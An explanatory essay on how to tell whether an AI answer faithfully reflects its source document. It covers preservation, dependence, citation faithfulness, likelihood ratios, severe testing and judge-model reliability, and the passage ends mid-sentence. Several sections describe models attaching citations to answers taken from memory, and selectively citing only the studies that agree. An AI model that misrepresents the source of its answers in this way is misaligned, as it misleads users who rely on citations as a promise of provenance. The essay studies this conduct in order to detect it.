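# Interpretive evidence and proof of fidelity in judging whether an AI answer reflects its source

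## What it means for an answer to reflect its source

Many AI systems answer questions from documents. For example, a tenant uploads a lease and asks about the notice period, or a search engine fetches a dozen web pages and writes a paragraph with links under it. A language model (a program that learned to write from very large amounts of text) writes the answer, and readers usually assume it came from the document. The *source* is the document or passage that the answer should reflect, whether the user supplied it or the system found it. Researchers call an answer that reflects its source "faithful" or "grounded", though they have used both words with several different meanings.

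The usual check is to read the answer alongside its source. This catches many problems, but even when the two agree, the answer may not have come from the source, or it may leave out half of what mattered in it.

### Three answers from one report

Take an invented case. According to a medical report, a drug reduced relapse "in adults under 65, in one 12-week trial". A user gives the report to a model and asks what the drug does for relapse. The model might write any of these:

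- The full answer: "In one 12-week trial, the drug reduced relapse in adults under 65."
- The trimmed answer: "The drug reduced relapse in a trial."
- The general answer: "The drug reduces relapse."

An answer is *consistent* with its source when it does not contradict it. All three answers meet this standard. Even the general answer does, though no single 12-week trial could establish it, because nothing in the report rules out that the drug works for everybody.

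*Preservation* is stricter. It requires the answer to keep the source's content on the question, including its conditions, scope, negations and degree of certainty. Only the full answer does this. The trimmed answer is true if the report is true, but it leaves out the part that a doctor with a 70-year-old patient needed. The general answer drops the conditions and also changes the past tense, which ties a result to the people in the trial, to a timeless present. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, count that change of tense alone as a broadening of the claim.

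"The drug reduces relapse" is also a generic, a present-tense generalisation without a word like "some" or "most" to show how widely it applies. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, point out that "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" can refer to some people, many or all. They also found that laypeople take scientific generics to apply more widely than most scientists do, and that the two chatbots they tested rated them as applying more widely still. A patient may therefore take the general answer as a promise that the drug will work, even if a scientist would consider it harmless shorthand.

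Graders can compare an answer with its source more or less strictly. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an exact match of words, a valid paraphrase (same truth conditions, different words) and entailment, where the answer logically follows from the source. The trimmed answer follows from the report but doesn't paraphrase it. Most of the earlier work the paper reviews relies on entailment, and even a perfect entailment test will pass the trimmed answer. The grader may be a person or, since people are slow and expensive, a second language model, called the *judge model*.

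Whether an answer preserves its source also depends on what the user asked. If the user asked how long the trial lasted, the answer "twelve weeks" can leave out the age limit without losing anything the user asked about.

An answer can preserve what a source says without having come from it. Suppose the trial was well known and the model was trained on articles about it. The model could then write the full answer, word for word, with the report deleted. *Model memory* is the information a model learned in training and can use without being given a source. (Researchers call this "parametric knowledge" because it is stored in the model's numerical parameters.) *Dependence* means that the answer has its content because the source has that content, so a different source would have produced a different answer. *Fidelity* is preservation and dependence together.

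An answer can depend on its source without preserving the source's content or even being consistent with it. If a model misreads "under 65" in a report as "over 65", its answer is wrong about the report but still depends on it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of case. A search for the passage that caused the false statement would find the one the model misread, even though a search for supporting passages might find none.

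| Answer | How it came about | Consistency | Preservation | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The model took it from the report | yes | yes | yes |
| Full | The model produced it from memory | yes | yes | no |
| Trimmed | The model took it from the report | yes | no | yes |
| General | The model took it from the report | yes, loosely | no | yes |
| "The drug reduced relapse in adults over 65" | The model misread the report | no | no | yes |

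Only the top row has fidelity. The row beneath it contains the same sentence, so even a careful reader cannot tell the two apart.

The definition of dependence involves changing the source rather than removing it. Suppose the model has the trial in memory and also reads the report. In a *no-source run*, a tester asks the same question without the report and gets the same answer. This shows that the model could have answered without the report, but not whether it did. *Paired sources* are two versions of one document that differ only in the fact or wording under test, such as one report with "12-week" and another with "16-week". If the answer changes from 12 to 16 with the report, then the report determined that detail, whatever the model had in memory. If the answer stays at 12, the number came from somewhere else. This pair tests only the length of the trial, so testing the age limit requires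 another pair.

Fidelity also differs from truth. If the report gives the wrong number of relapses, a faithful answer repeats the error. A model that used better knowledge to correct the number would be more accurate but less faithful.

### How a system comes to cite a passage

Systems that look up their own sources mostly use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG): the system fetches documents and a model answers from them. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes the change in terms of probabilities. A model on its own gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $P(y \mid x)$. With retrieval, the system fetches document $d$ with probability $P(d \mid x)$, and the model then writes $y$ with probability $P(y \mid x, d)$. Summing over the documents that the system might fetch gives

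$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, d).$$

The model that computes $P(y \mid x, d)$ still has everything it learned in training, so both its memory and the document influence the answer. The formula doesn't specify how much of the answer is due to each. Knowledge from memory also has no passage to cite. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that a model stores knowledge implicitly in its weights, which makes provenance difficult to trace.

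Current products follow the same outline. With Google's search tool for its Gemini models, the model decides whether a search would improve the answer, writes the queries, processes the results and composes a response. The developer receives the text with annotations that link parts of it to web addresses. Anthropic's documentation page *Citations* describes a comparable feature for documents the user supplies. The system splits the text into sentences and returns the passages that support each claim. The page's first example pairs a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." with a question about the colours of the grass and the sky. A citation to those sentences would be correct even if the document had made no difference to the answer, since any current model can answer that question without it.

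### Faithful citations

*Citation correctness* means that the cited passage supports the sentence to which the system attached it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, argue that this is not enough to justify a reader's trust. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, put the reason well when they call the citation marker "a promise about provenance". On the definition that Wallat and colleagues offer, a citation is faithful when

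1. the cited document was in the context, that is, among the documents the system had retrieved for the model;
2. the document supports the statement;
3. the document causally affected the statement.

*Citation faithfulness* therefore includes correctness and adds a cause.

Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model has two documents before it. One reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the other is about Berlin's night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document about the capital. Perhaps it took the answer from there. Or perhaps it had the answer from training and then attached a citation to a passage that seemed to fit, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalisation*. The output is the same to the letter. A reader would have something to notice only if the model had cited the night-life document, where the word "Berlin" appears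 but the fact does not. (Wallat and colleagues went on to look for post-rationalisation by planting phrases from a model's answers in other documents.)

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) distinguish two questions: "Could this source support the claim?" and "Did this source cause the claim?" They hold that answering the second requires looking inside the model, not just at its inputs and outputs. That is right for a single answer and its source, but arguably too strong if a tester can alter the source and run the model again, which also involves only inputs and outputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues build on this kind of test. They reason that if part of the context really led to a statement, removing that part should substantially affect the response.

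If a model is rerun after the relevant information in a cited document has been altered, Wallat and colleagues expect a faithful model either to change its statement or to reach it by another route, such as a different document or its own memory. An unchanged answer would therefore not show that the original citation was unfaithful. Dependence, as defined above, is stricter because it requires the answer itself to change.

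In another respect, fidelity requires more than a faithful citation does. The drug report supports the trimmed answer and may well have caused it, so a citation from that answer to the report could meet all three conditions even though the answer omits the age limit and the length of the trial.

The terms in this field are easy to confuse. Some papers use "answer faithfulness" to mean correctness, the extent to which a document supports a statement. Worledge and colleagues write "corroborative" for support and "contributive" for causal influence. They define "contributive" for training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply it to documents in the context. Worledge and colleagues also note that corroboration is independent of the model, because the same passages would support the same sentence if another model had produced it. Causal influence does depend on the model, since the other model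 may never have been given those passages.

The terms "interpretive evidence" and "proof of fidelity" come from Gautier Dorval's online glossary. Its entries *Interpretive evidence vs proof of fidelity* (2026) and *Proof of fidelity* (2026) require an answer to preserve scope, exclusions and negations, but report no experiments. Dorval uses "interpretive evidence" for almost any record that bears on an AI output. In a narrower, more practical sense, *interpretive evidence* comes from reading an answer beside its source and judging that they agree. *Proof of fidelity* is a demonstration that the answer preserves what the source says and depends on it, within stated limits, using a test that an unfaithful system would probably fail. Noticing that the full answer matches the report gives interpretive evidence, which is weaker the more likely the match was anyway. If "12-week" is changed to "16-week"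 in the report and the answer changes too, that is a step towards proof for that one detail.

### One answer and the system behind it

People often confuse whether a particular answer is faithful with whether a system generally gives faithful answers. A doctor reading an answer needs to know whether that answer is faithful, while a hospital choosing between two products needs to know how often each one gives faithful answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in a neighbouring field, the study of whether models' explanations of their answers match what influenced those answers. They write that a question-level measure can help a user decide whether to trust an answer to a specific question, and that a dataset-level measure can help in selecting a model. They define the dataset-level score as the mean of the question-level scores.

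A system's overall rate of faithful answers does not show whether a particular answer is faithful. If a system is faithful in 95 of 100 answers about drug trials, a doctor reading one of them still does not know whether it is among the other five. If the trial is famous, the answer may be less likely to be faithful than the average suggests, because the model may draw on its memory of the trial instead of the source. Proving that one answer is faithful also reveals little about the next hundred.

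A single answer is also harder to test than it looks, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the same question about two job candidates 100 times, and it preferred one candidate in 74% of the trials and the other in 26%. So when a tester edits the drug report, asks again and gets a different answer, either the edit or chance may be responsible. To test a system, the tester can run each version of the report many times and compare how often each answer appears. But repetition doesn't show what one particular run would have produced with the edited report.

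*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) makes this question precise. The method treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as the result of the model's probabilities and some random numbers, and it reuses the random numbers from the original run in the alternative one. For the drug report, this would mean rerunning the model on the edited version with the same random numbers, so that any difference in the answer is due to the edit. This requires control over the model's sampling, which users of commercial services seldom have. The result also depends on an assumption about how chance enters the process, because different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities but different alternative answers.

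A finding about a model's fidelity applies to the model together with its instructions and retriever. In an experiment from *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model answered 83.7% of a set of questions correctly without documents, about six percentage points more than with the passages that a retriever had found. Asked "What team did Kaepernick play for?", the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without documents and "Not enough information" with them. When the same model received three true but irrelevant passages and was told to answer only from the context, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. The runs without documents needed a different instruction, so the comparison is not exact, but the instruction is also part of the set-up in which the model's fidelity is judged.

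## Why a matching answer is weak evidence

The full answer about the drug trial reads the same whether the model took it from the report or from memory. A match is still some evidence that the model used the report, but that evidence is weaker the more often a model without the report would also have matched it.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose there are only two explanations for a match: the answer came from the source, or it came from model memory. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a match if the answer came from the source, divided by the probability of a match if it came from memory. Multiplying the odds before the match by this ratio gives the odds after it:

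$$\frac{P(\text{source} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{memory} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{source})}{P(\text{memory})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{source})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{memory})}$$

Suppose a model using the report gives a matching answer 95% of the time, since it occasionally misreads, and a model answering from memory does so 80% of the time, since the trial is well known. The 80% is plausible, since the model that failed the Kaepernick question answered 83.7% of its question set correctly with no documents. A matching answer is then 1.19 times (0.95/0.80) as likely if the model used the report as if it answered from memory. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely before seeing the answer should now put the probability that the model used the report at 54%.

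A mismatch is stronger evidence. It happens 5% of the time when the AI uses the report and 20% of the time when it answers from memory, so it divides the odds that the AI used the report by four, lowering an even chance to 20%. Comparing answers with their sources is therefore worth doing, but it is much better at finding failures than at confirming successes.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found that between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory, depending on the model. A reader might therefore reasonably start out 90% confident that a claim came from the source, rather than at even odds. A match then raises that confidence to 91%. The reader may well be right, but nearly all of that confidence was there before the comparison.

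If ten matches are independent, their ratios of 1.19 multiply to about 5.6, which raises even odds to 85%. But ten questions about one famous trial are not independent, because a model trained on articles about the trial probably has most of the facts or few of them. In the extreme case, the model remembers either the whole trial or none of it, and reads either the whole report correctly or none of it, so ten matches are worth exactly as much as one. The multiplication also assumes that all ten answers came from the same place, either the report or memory. If the model takes the dosage from the report and the trial's length from memory, a match on the dosage is no evidence about the length, and each answer is supported only by its own ratio of 1.19.

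The match is weak evidence because a model has a 0.80 chance of giving the same answer without the source, so the problem is worst on subjects that models have seen a lot of. If a lease that only the tenant and the landlord have read sets a notice period of 73 days, hardly any model would produce that number without the lease, and a match alone is strong evidence that the model used it. If the lease sets two months, a model might guess right 30% of the time, and the ratio drops to about 3.2.

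A tester can create the 73-day situation on purpose by editing the source. Suppose the tester changes the trial length in the report to an invented figure, 17 weeks, and the model answers "17 weeks". It would give that answer from memory perhaps 1% of the time. The ratio is 0.95/0.01, or 95, which moves even odds to 99%. It would take 27 ordinary matches, all independent and all by the same route, to provide as much evidence. The invented value has to be one that the model would hardly ever produce from memory. If the tester had picked a common trial length that the model produces from memory 10% of the time, the ratio would be only 9.5.

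*FIDES* (2026), which compares methods for keeping models to their retrieved text, tests them with edited passages. The score on an ordinary question-answering benchmark depends both on whether the system found a good passage and on whether the model followed it. Giving the model a fixed passage with one fact changed tests only whether it follows the passage.

Post-rationalisation, in which a model picks a citation to fit an answer it already has, lowers the ratio further. The answer and citation then agree "by construction", as Abbas and colleagues put it, so the probability of a match when the answer came from memory rises towards 0.95 and the ratio falls towards 1. Abbas and colleagues also tested an automatic checker, which scores how well a passage supports a claim, on claims whose origin they had established by editing the passages. On all six models, it did no better than chance at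 telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages.

They blame the way such citations arise, but that can only be part of the explanation. In their test, the claims from memory contradicted the edited passages, and a careful reader would have noticed, so the checker was also partly at fault. Unedited passages often don't contradict claims from memory, and then even a perfect checker can't tell where the claims came from.

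### Severe tests

Philosophy of science also has the principle that passing an easy test proves little. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2019) counts a conjecture as severely tested only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false. Her longer article of the same title (Mayo, 2026) divides this requirement in two. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and there must be a high probability that the hypothesis "would not have passed the test so well" if it were false. The word "severe" is Karl Popper's, though Mayo thinks he never worked the idea out adequately.

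The hypothesis here is that the answer came from the report. An ordinary match meets the requirement that the evidence agree with the hypothesis. But an answer from memory would differ from the report only 20% of the time. If the report gave the invented figure of 17 weeks, an answer from memory would differ from it 99% of the time.

*Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) gives a weaker version of the requirement, under which agreement is no evidence for a claim if the test would very probably have produced equally good agreement were the claim false. By that standard, a match on a famous trial is arguably no evidence. By the likelihood ratio, which is 1.19, the match is slight evidence, but at that size the difference hardly matters.

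Mayo insists in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) that a test is severe only in relation to a particular claim. The edit to 17 weeks severely tests only the claim that the answer took the trial's length from the report.

Mayo would not be satisfied with the arithmetic above. In the 2026 article, Mayo argues that likelihood ratios, which statisticians call Bayes factors when they use them as tests, can strongly support a poorly tested hypothesis. One reason is that a ratio compares only two hypotheses, and both may be wrong. For example, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that rival by an infinite factor, even though one swan barely tests the 90% figure.

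A number in an answer may also come from another document in the context or from the wording of the question, rather than from the cited source or the model's memory. If "17 weeks" also appears in a second retrieved document, the answer "17 weeks" still counts 95 to 1 against memory, but it doesn't favour the cited report over the other document. Abbas and colleagues replaced each value in every retrieved passage, including titles, and excluded cases in which the original value appeared in the question, so that it couldn't reach the model through another passage or the question. Because they changed all the passages together, their results apply to the passages as a group and can't isolate the effect of the one the model cited.

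### Matches that come cheap

Mayo's other reason is selection, one of several ways an answer can match its source without fidelity. The simplest way is by chance, when a question has few possible answers. Suppose a model has the answer in memory 80% of the time and otherwise guesses at random. On yes-or-no questions, it will match the source 90% of the time without reading it, which lowers the ratio from 1.19 to 1.06. A model with no memory of the subject will still get half of these questions right.

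The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can also produce a match. *Generative Misinterpretation*, an article by Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein in a Harvard law journal, examines attempts by judges and scholars to have language models interpret legal texts. One case concerned a prenuptial agreement that treated the marriage as lasting until either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing and filed again several years later, and the dispute was over which filing counted. When Grimmelman and colleagues gave versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 the two filings as options A and B, almost all of them chose A, whichever filing it stood for. A tester who listed the right filing first would therefore have seen a match.

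Some questions are too narrow to test whether a system preserves a source's conditions. Asked "How long was the trial?", a system would answer "twelve weeks" whether it would have kept or dropped the age limit in a fuller answer. The match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence of preservation, and a thousand more questions like it wouldn't change that. If the tester edits the sources, short factual questions can show that the answers depend on them, but not that the system preserves their conditions.

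A matching answer is also weak evidence when someone has picked it from many. Suppose a model without the source would match only 30% of the time. If a salesperson asks it ten questions, there is a 97% chance that at least one answer will match and can be shown to the customer. Selection spoils good tests too. If a model would produce an invented value from memory once in a hundred tries, that value has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred tries. According to *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)*, when researchers search their data for a pattern and then announce it, the claim may be right, but "it is right for the wrong reason".

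Statisticians disagree about whether selection changes the weight of the data. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, to whom Mayo is responding, hold that the severity of a test doesn't change the evidence. The two camps could probably agree about the salesperson's case if they described the evidence properly. The customer has learned that the salesperson found a match to show, which is nearly as likely if the model answers from memory as if it reads the source.

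An experiment's design can also introduce selection effects. Khan and Bhuyan pasted words from a model's answer into a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, then reran the model to see whether it would cite that passage. Without the pasted words, the rate was 100%, because they had picked only passages that the model was already citing. With the pasted words, it was 79% to 90%, depending on the dataset. That high rate came from the way they chose the passages, so it isn't evidence that pasted words attract citations.

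A match may also be due to chance if the model is run only once. In a 2024 insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping", and it answered yes. Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same questions to ChatGPT-3.5, and it answered no. Over 1,000 repetitions with Newsom's wording, a GPT-3.5 model answered yes twice as often as no. When the researchers changed the opening question from "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" to "whats landscaping mean?", the model answered no six times as often as yes. Comparing one run with one dictionary would therefore have given a match or a mismatch more or less by chance.

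In a later case, Newsom put a question to three models ten times each and found the broad agreement among the thirty answers reassuring. Repeating a question helps show that an answer didn't arise by chance, but a model that learned the answer in training may still give it every time. Grimmelman and colleagues make a similar point about correctness, that consistent answers add weight only if there is already some reason to think they track the meaning of the words.

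### Is it enough to check the output?

All of this assumes that it matters how the model arrived at its answer, and there is a good case that it doesn't. Whether an answer preserves its source depends only on the two texts. A reader can settle the question by comparing the full answer with the drug report, checking the age limit, the length of the trial and the tense of the verb. This doesn't require probabilities, which are useful for inferring what can't be observed. The result is the same whether the model read the report, remembered the trial or picked its words at random. Worledge and colleagues noted that if a source supports a sentence, it equally supports the same sentence written by any other model.

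*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard of this kind, called *attributable to identified sources*. A system supplies a statement $s$ along with one or more passages $P$. The statement is attributable if a generic hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to $P$, $s$". The standard does not consider how the system produced $s$.

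The standard applies to what a sentence means in context. In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The grader expands this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out" and checks the expanded sentence against the source. A paragraph with Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports it, although the grader has to subtract one date from the other.

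Rashkin and colleagues' graders first read the output without the source and decided whether they could understand it, because people who can see the source tend to fill in the gaps in a vague answer. Then they saw the source and judged whether it fully supported everything in the output. Under their instructions, an output failed if its wording was misleading, if it changed even slight details or if it left out important context. "The drug reduced relapse in a trial" should therefore fail, though it would pass a plain entailment test, so the standard comes close to preservation.

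The comparison is difficult to carry out in practice. The generic hearer is an idealisation, and real graders differ in background and expertise. Graders could also flag a source as too hard to judge if understanding it took expert knowledge, which would probably remove a fair number of medical reports. But the objection concerns what a complete comparison would show.

The objection is right that once somebody has compared an answer with its source in full, evidence that the answer depends on the source adds nothing to what they know about whether it preserves the source's content. Evidence of dependence can't replace the comparison either, because an answer that omits part of its source may still depend on it. Dependence also isn't always desirable. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) points out that relying more on retrieved evidence can be the wrong behaviour when that evidence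 is false.

People seldom compare every AI answer in full with its source. Anyone who did would have read the source and hardly needed the answer. People usually check a few answers and trust the rest, so they need to know what they can infer from the checked answers about the unchecked ones.

Output checks can also do this, up to a point. If a hospital draws 200 answers at random, compares each one in full with its source and finds that 190 preserve it, the hospital has a fair estimate for other answers of the same kind, without needing a theory of how the model works. The estimate becomes unreliable when the new cases differ from the old ones. Suppose two systems both preserve the source in 95% of their answers about well-known trials, but one draws on the reports and the other mostly on memorized information about the trials. If both are given a report on a trial that ended last week,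 or a corrected version of an old report with a different relapse figure, the first system should do about as well as before, while the second will give the old figure or a guess. Checking more answers about the well-known trials would not have revealed this difference.

Knowing how a model arrived at a statement also helps people correct its errors. Worledge and colleagues observe that finding support for a statement does little to explain why the model wrote it, so it offers little help in correcting the model when the statement is wrong. For example, replacing a faulty report can fix a wrong relapse figure that the model took from it, but may change nothing if the figure came from the model's memory.

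A citation also implies that a statement came from the cited document, which in some systems is false by design. Wallat and colleagues describe generate-then-retrieve, in which the model writes an answer and the system then searches for supporting evidence. Every sentence of such an answer could pass Rashkin and colleagues' test even though none of it could have come from the cited documents, because the model had not seen them.

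A system that answers from memory and then looks for support will tend to cite the passages that agree and leave out those that don't. Suppose that three of five retrieved studies found no effect on relapse. A system that started from the answer that the drug is effective could correctly cite the other two without mentioning these three. Its citations would look just as good whichever way the evidence leaned, and Mayo's requirement excludes that sort of agreement. The cited passages are still real and support the answer, and one could even argue that the model's training and the documents are two partly separate sources that agree. A system that bases its answer on the passages can also neglect inconvenient studies, but those studies at least had a chance to change its answer. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a faithful model answering from memory should either cite itself or leave the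 citation out.

### The same dispute in law

Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, gave Claude the briefs from Supreme Court cases and asked it to decide them. It decided 27 of 37 cases the way the Court had, and Unikowsky wrote that its analysis was frequently more persuasive than the Court's. Grimmelman and colleagues object that enthusiasts like Unikowsky "treat the persuasiveness of the output as proof that the process was principled". They think the experiments show instead that a machine can produce persuasive legal writing without doing the legal reasoning.

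They distinguish the view that a persuasive opinion is a sign of sound reasoning from the view that it has authority whatever produced it. The first view relies on an inference to the best explanation, so the strength of the evidence depends on what else could have produced the text. In their example, a cogent essay used to be good evidence that a student had mastered the subject, because it was hard to write one otherwise. Once students had language models, an equally good essay became weaker evidence. Students who hadn't mastered the subject were now more likely to produce one, which lowered the likelihood ratio. At least two of the three authors have since replaced take-home exams with supervised ones in class. Reading the essays more closely would not have helped them much, because they needed a test that a student who didn't know the material would probably fail.

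The view that the process is irrelevant is more plausible in some fields than in others. Grimmelman and colleagues point out that a correct mathematical proof stays correct even if its author says it came as a divine message. A judge who admitted to deciding a case that way, or by seeing which labelled box a pet octopus ate from, would undermine the ruling however well the opinion read, because the law's authority rests partly on how judges reach their decisions. An AI answer about what the lease says is like the proof, because anyone with the lease can check it, but a citation that purports to show where the answer came from is more like the judge's opinion.

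The legal parallel somewhat favours the sceptics, because legal interpretation has no agreed measure of accuracy. When Claude and the Supreme Court disagreed, Unikowsky could conclude that Claude had the better argument. A tenant's question about a lease usually leaves less room for that kind of judgement. If the lease specifies 73 days and the answer gives 60, the answer misreports the lease, however persuasive it sounds. Checking the output can therefore establish more about an answer's content with a lease than with a court case.

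## What comparing answers with sources shows

In spring 2026, researchers collected more than 760,000 citations from AI answers and compared them with the web pages they linked to. In about three cases out of ten, the page did not support the answer. A year earlier, journalists at 22 public broadcasters had found serious sourcing problems in about the same share of AI answers to news questions. Figures like these depend heavily on who did the grading and what counted as a failure.

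### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose a model reads the drug report and writes: "In one 12-week trial, the drug reduced relapse in adults under 65 and caused few side effects." The report doesn't mention side effects. A grader who has to give the whole sentence one mark must either pass an invention or fail a sentence that is mostly right. Many methods therefore split an answer into smaller claims and check each one against the source:

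1. The trial lasted 12 weeks.
2. The drug reduced relapse in adults under 65.
3. The drug caused few side effects.

The report supports the first two claims but not the third. If $s_i$ is 1 when the source supports claim $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, there are two obvious ways to score an answer with $n$ claims:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \text{strict} = \min(s_1, \dots, s_n).$$

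This answer scores 0.67 on the average and 0 on the strict rule, under which one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. RAGAS, an evaluation tool for RAG systems, reports the average.

The checker may be a person, a judge model with written grading instructions, or an entailment classifier, a model trained only to decide whether one text follows from another. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) also describes a less direct method, in which a program generates questions from a summary, answers them from both the summary and the document, and compares the two sets of answers.

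Splitting a sentence into separate claims can cause mistakes. Suppose the trial had also included people over 65, in whom the drug had no effect, and the model wrote that the drug "reduced relapse in adults over 65". A careless split gives "the drug reduced relapse" and "the trial included adults over 65". Both claims are true, so checking them separately would miss the error in the original sentence.

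A more basic limitation is that the check starts from the answer. The trimmed answer, "The drug reduced relapse in a trial", gets a full score because it contains no claim about age. To notice the omission, a grader would have to start from the report, list what the user's question called for, and look for each item in the answer.

### How people add up the sentences

Researchers usually measure automatic checkers against human judgement. Those who study summaries usually use the strict definition of faithfulness, but most benchmarks (public test sets) record only one human label for each whole summary. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the people who gave those labels had applied the strict definition.

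They took four benchmarks, split the summaries into sentences and had five openly available models judge every sentence. They then combined each judge's verdicts by the strict rule and by the average, and measured the correlation of each result with the human labels (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). On two benchmarks, AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, the average matched the human labels better for all five judges. On the other two, it did so for three of the five. Across all judges and benchmarks, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.46 for the strict rule and from 0.17 to 0.47 for the average. The table gives the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge, and the results of a manual review.

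| Benchmark | Sentences per summary | Correlation, strict rule | Correlation, average | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

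The correlations are clear evidence of averaging only on HaluEval, which has 20,000 summaries and margins of error of about 0.01. On the other benchmarks, the margins are mostly as large as the gaps. Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation to show that a lot of averaging can occur even when the gap is small. If 60% of the labels on AggreFact-CNN followed the average, the gap would be only 0.03. A small gap is therefore poor evidence for or against averaging.

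Mistakes by the judges could also produce this pattern, because the strict rule magnifies them. If a judge wrongly rejects one sound sentence in ten, a faultless summary of eight sentences has a 57% chance of at least one false rejection, which fails the whole summary under the strict rule but hardly changes the average. To test this explanation, an annotator labelled 492 sentences without seeing the judges' verdicts, and Zhang and colleagues calculated how much error the judges could make without undermining the argument. All five judges stayed within the limits. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the least accurate judge disagreed on up to 29%.

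The manual review is more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues selected summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which every judge had rejected at least one sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the "faithful" summaries. For up to 25 of them per benchmark, an annotator reread the sentences that all five judges had rejected. The annotator judged 61 of the 78 sentences unfaithful, or between 50% and 89% depending on the benchmark. The sample is small, and an annotator who sees only rejected sentences may be inclined to agree with the rejection. Some of the errors, especially on HaluEval, were menu text and other website boilerplate included in the summary. Still, if the reviewed sentences are typical, roughly three in ten "faithful" labels on AggreFact-Other are wrong, compared with one or two in a hundred on AggreFact-CNN.

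Averaging accuracy across an answer's sentences is the wrong rule for a doctor, because nine accurate sentences don't make up for an invented dosage in the tenth. Averaging also distorts the choice of automatic checkers. Developers rank checkers by how well they agree with human labels, so if the labels are lenient, a lenient checker will rank highest. Using shorter texts doesn't entirely solve the problem, since Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared labels for single sentences with labels for the smaller claims inside them. One remedy would be to have people label each claim and let a program apply the strict rule.

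### How reliable are judge models?

Judge models also make mistakes. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, scored all 3,560 sentences for faithfulness and several other qualities. People rated 60 of them for accuracy, nuance and coherence.

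In one excerpt, the interviewer exclaims, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. The human raters gave this an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it introduced information "not explicitly stated". In another case, the judge gave 5 to a sentence about a speaker's "extensive experience as an educator", which it considered faithful to the speaker's statement, but the human raters gave it 2.22. Han and colleagues conclude that the judge penalised sound inferences and gave too much credit for surface resemblance to the source.

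Han and colleagues found these examples by looking for the largest disagreements, so the examples show how a judge can go wrong but not how often. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the judge, because the human score covered nuance and coherence as well as accuracy, and a faithful sentence can still be a dull interpretation. Individual human raters weren't very consistent, so the researchers averaged three ratings for each sentence. The judge and the human raters agreed on which two of the five models were weakest, so the judge was good enough for rough sorting.

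A judge that rewards similar wording is a particular problem when checking whether an answer preserves what its source says. "The drug reduces relapse" takes almost all its words from the report but omits the age limit, while a careful paraphrase that includes the limit might share few of the report's words.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small pilot, tested judges on this kind of strengthened claim. In each of 30 cases, two models each answered a three-part question five times from reference material that often covered only some of the parts. A judge then decided, part by part, whether the model had answered from the material, added something to it, invented an answer or rightly declined to answer. Strengthening the material counted as adding to it. For example, when the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, a model answered the question about the sites' terms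 with a flat "No".

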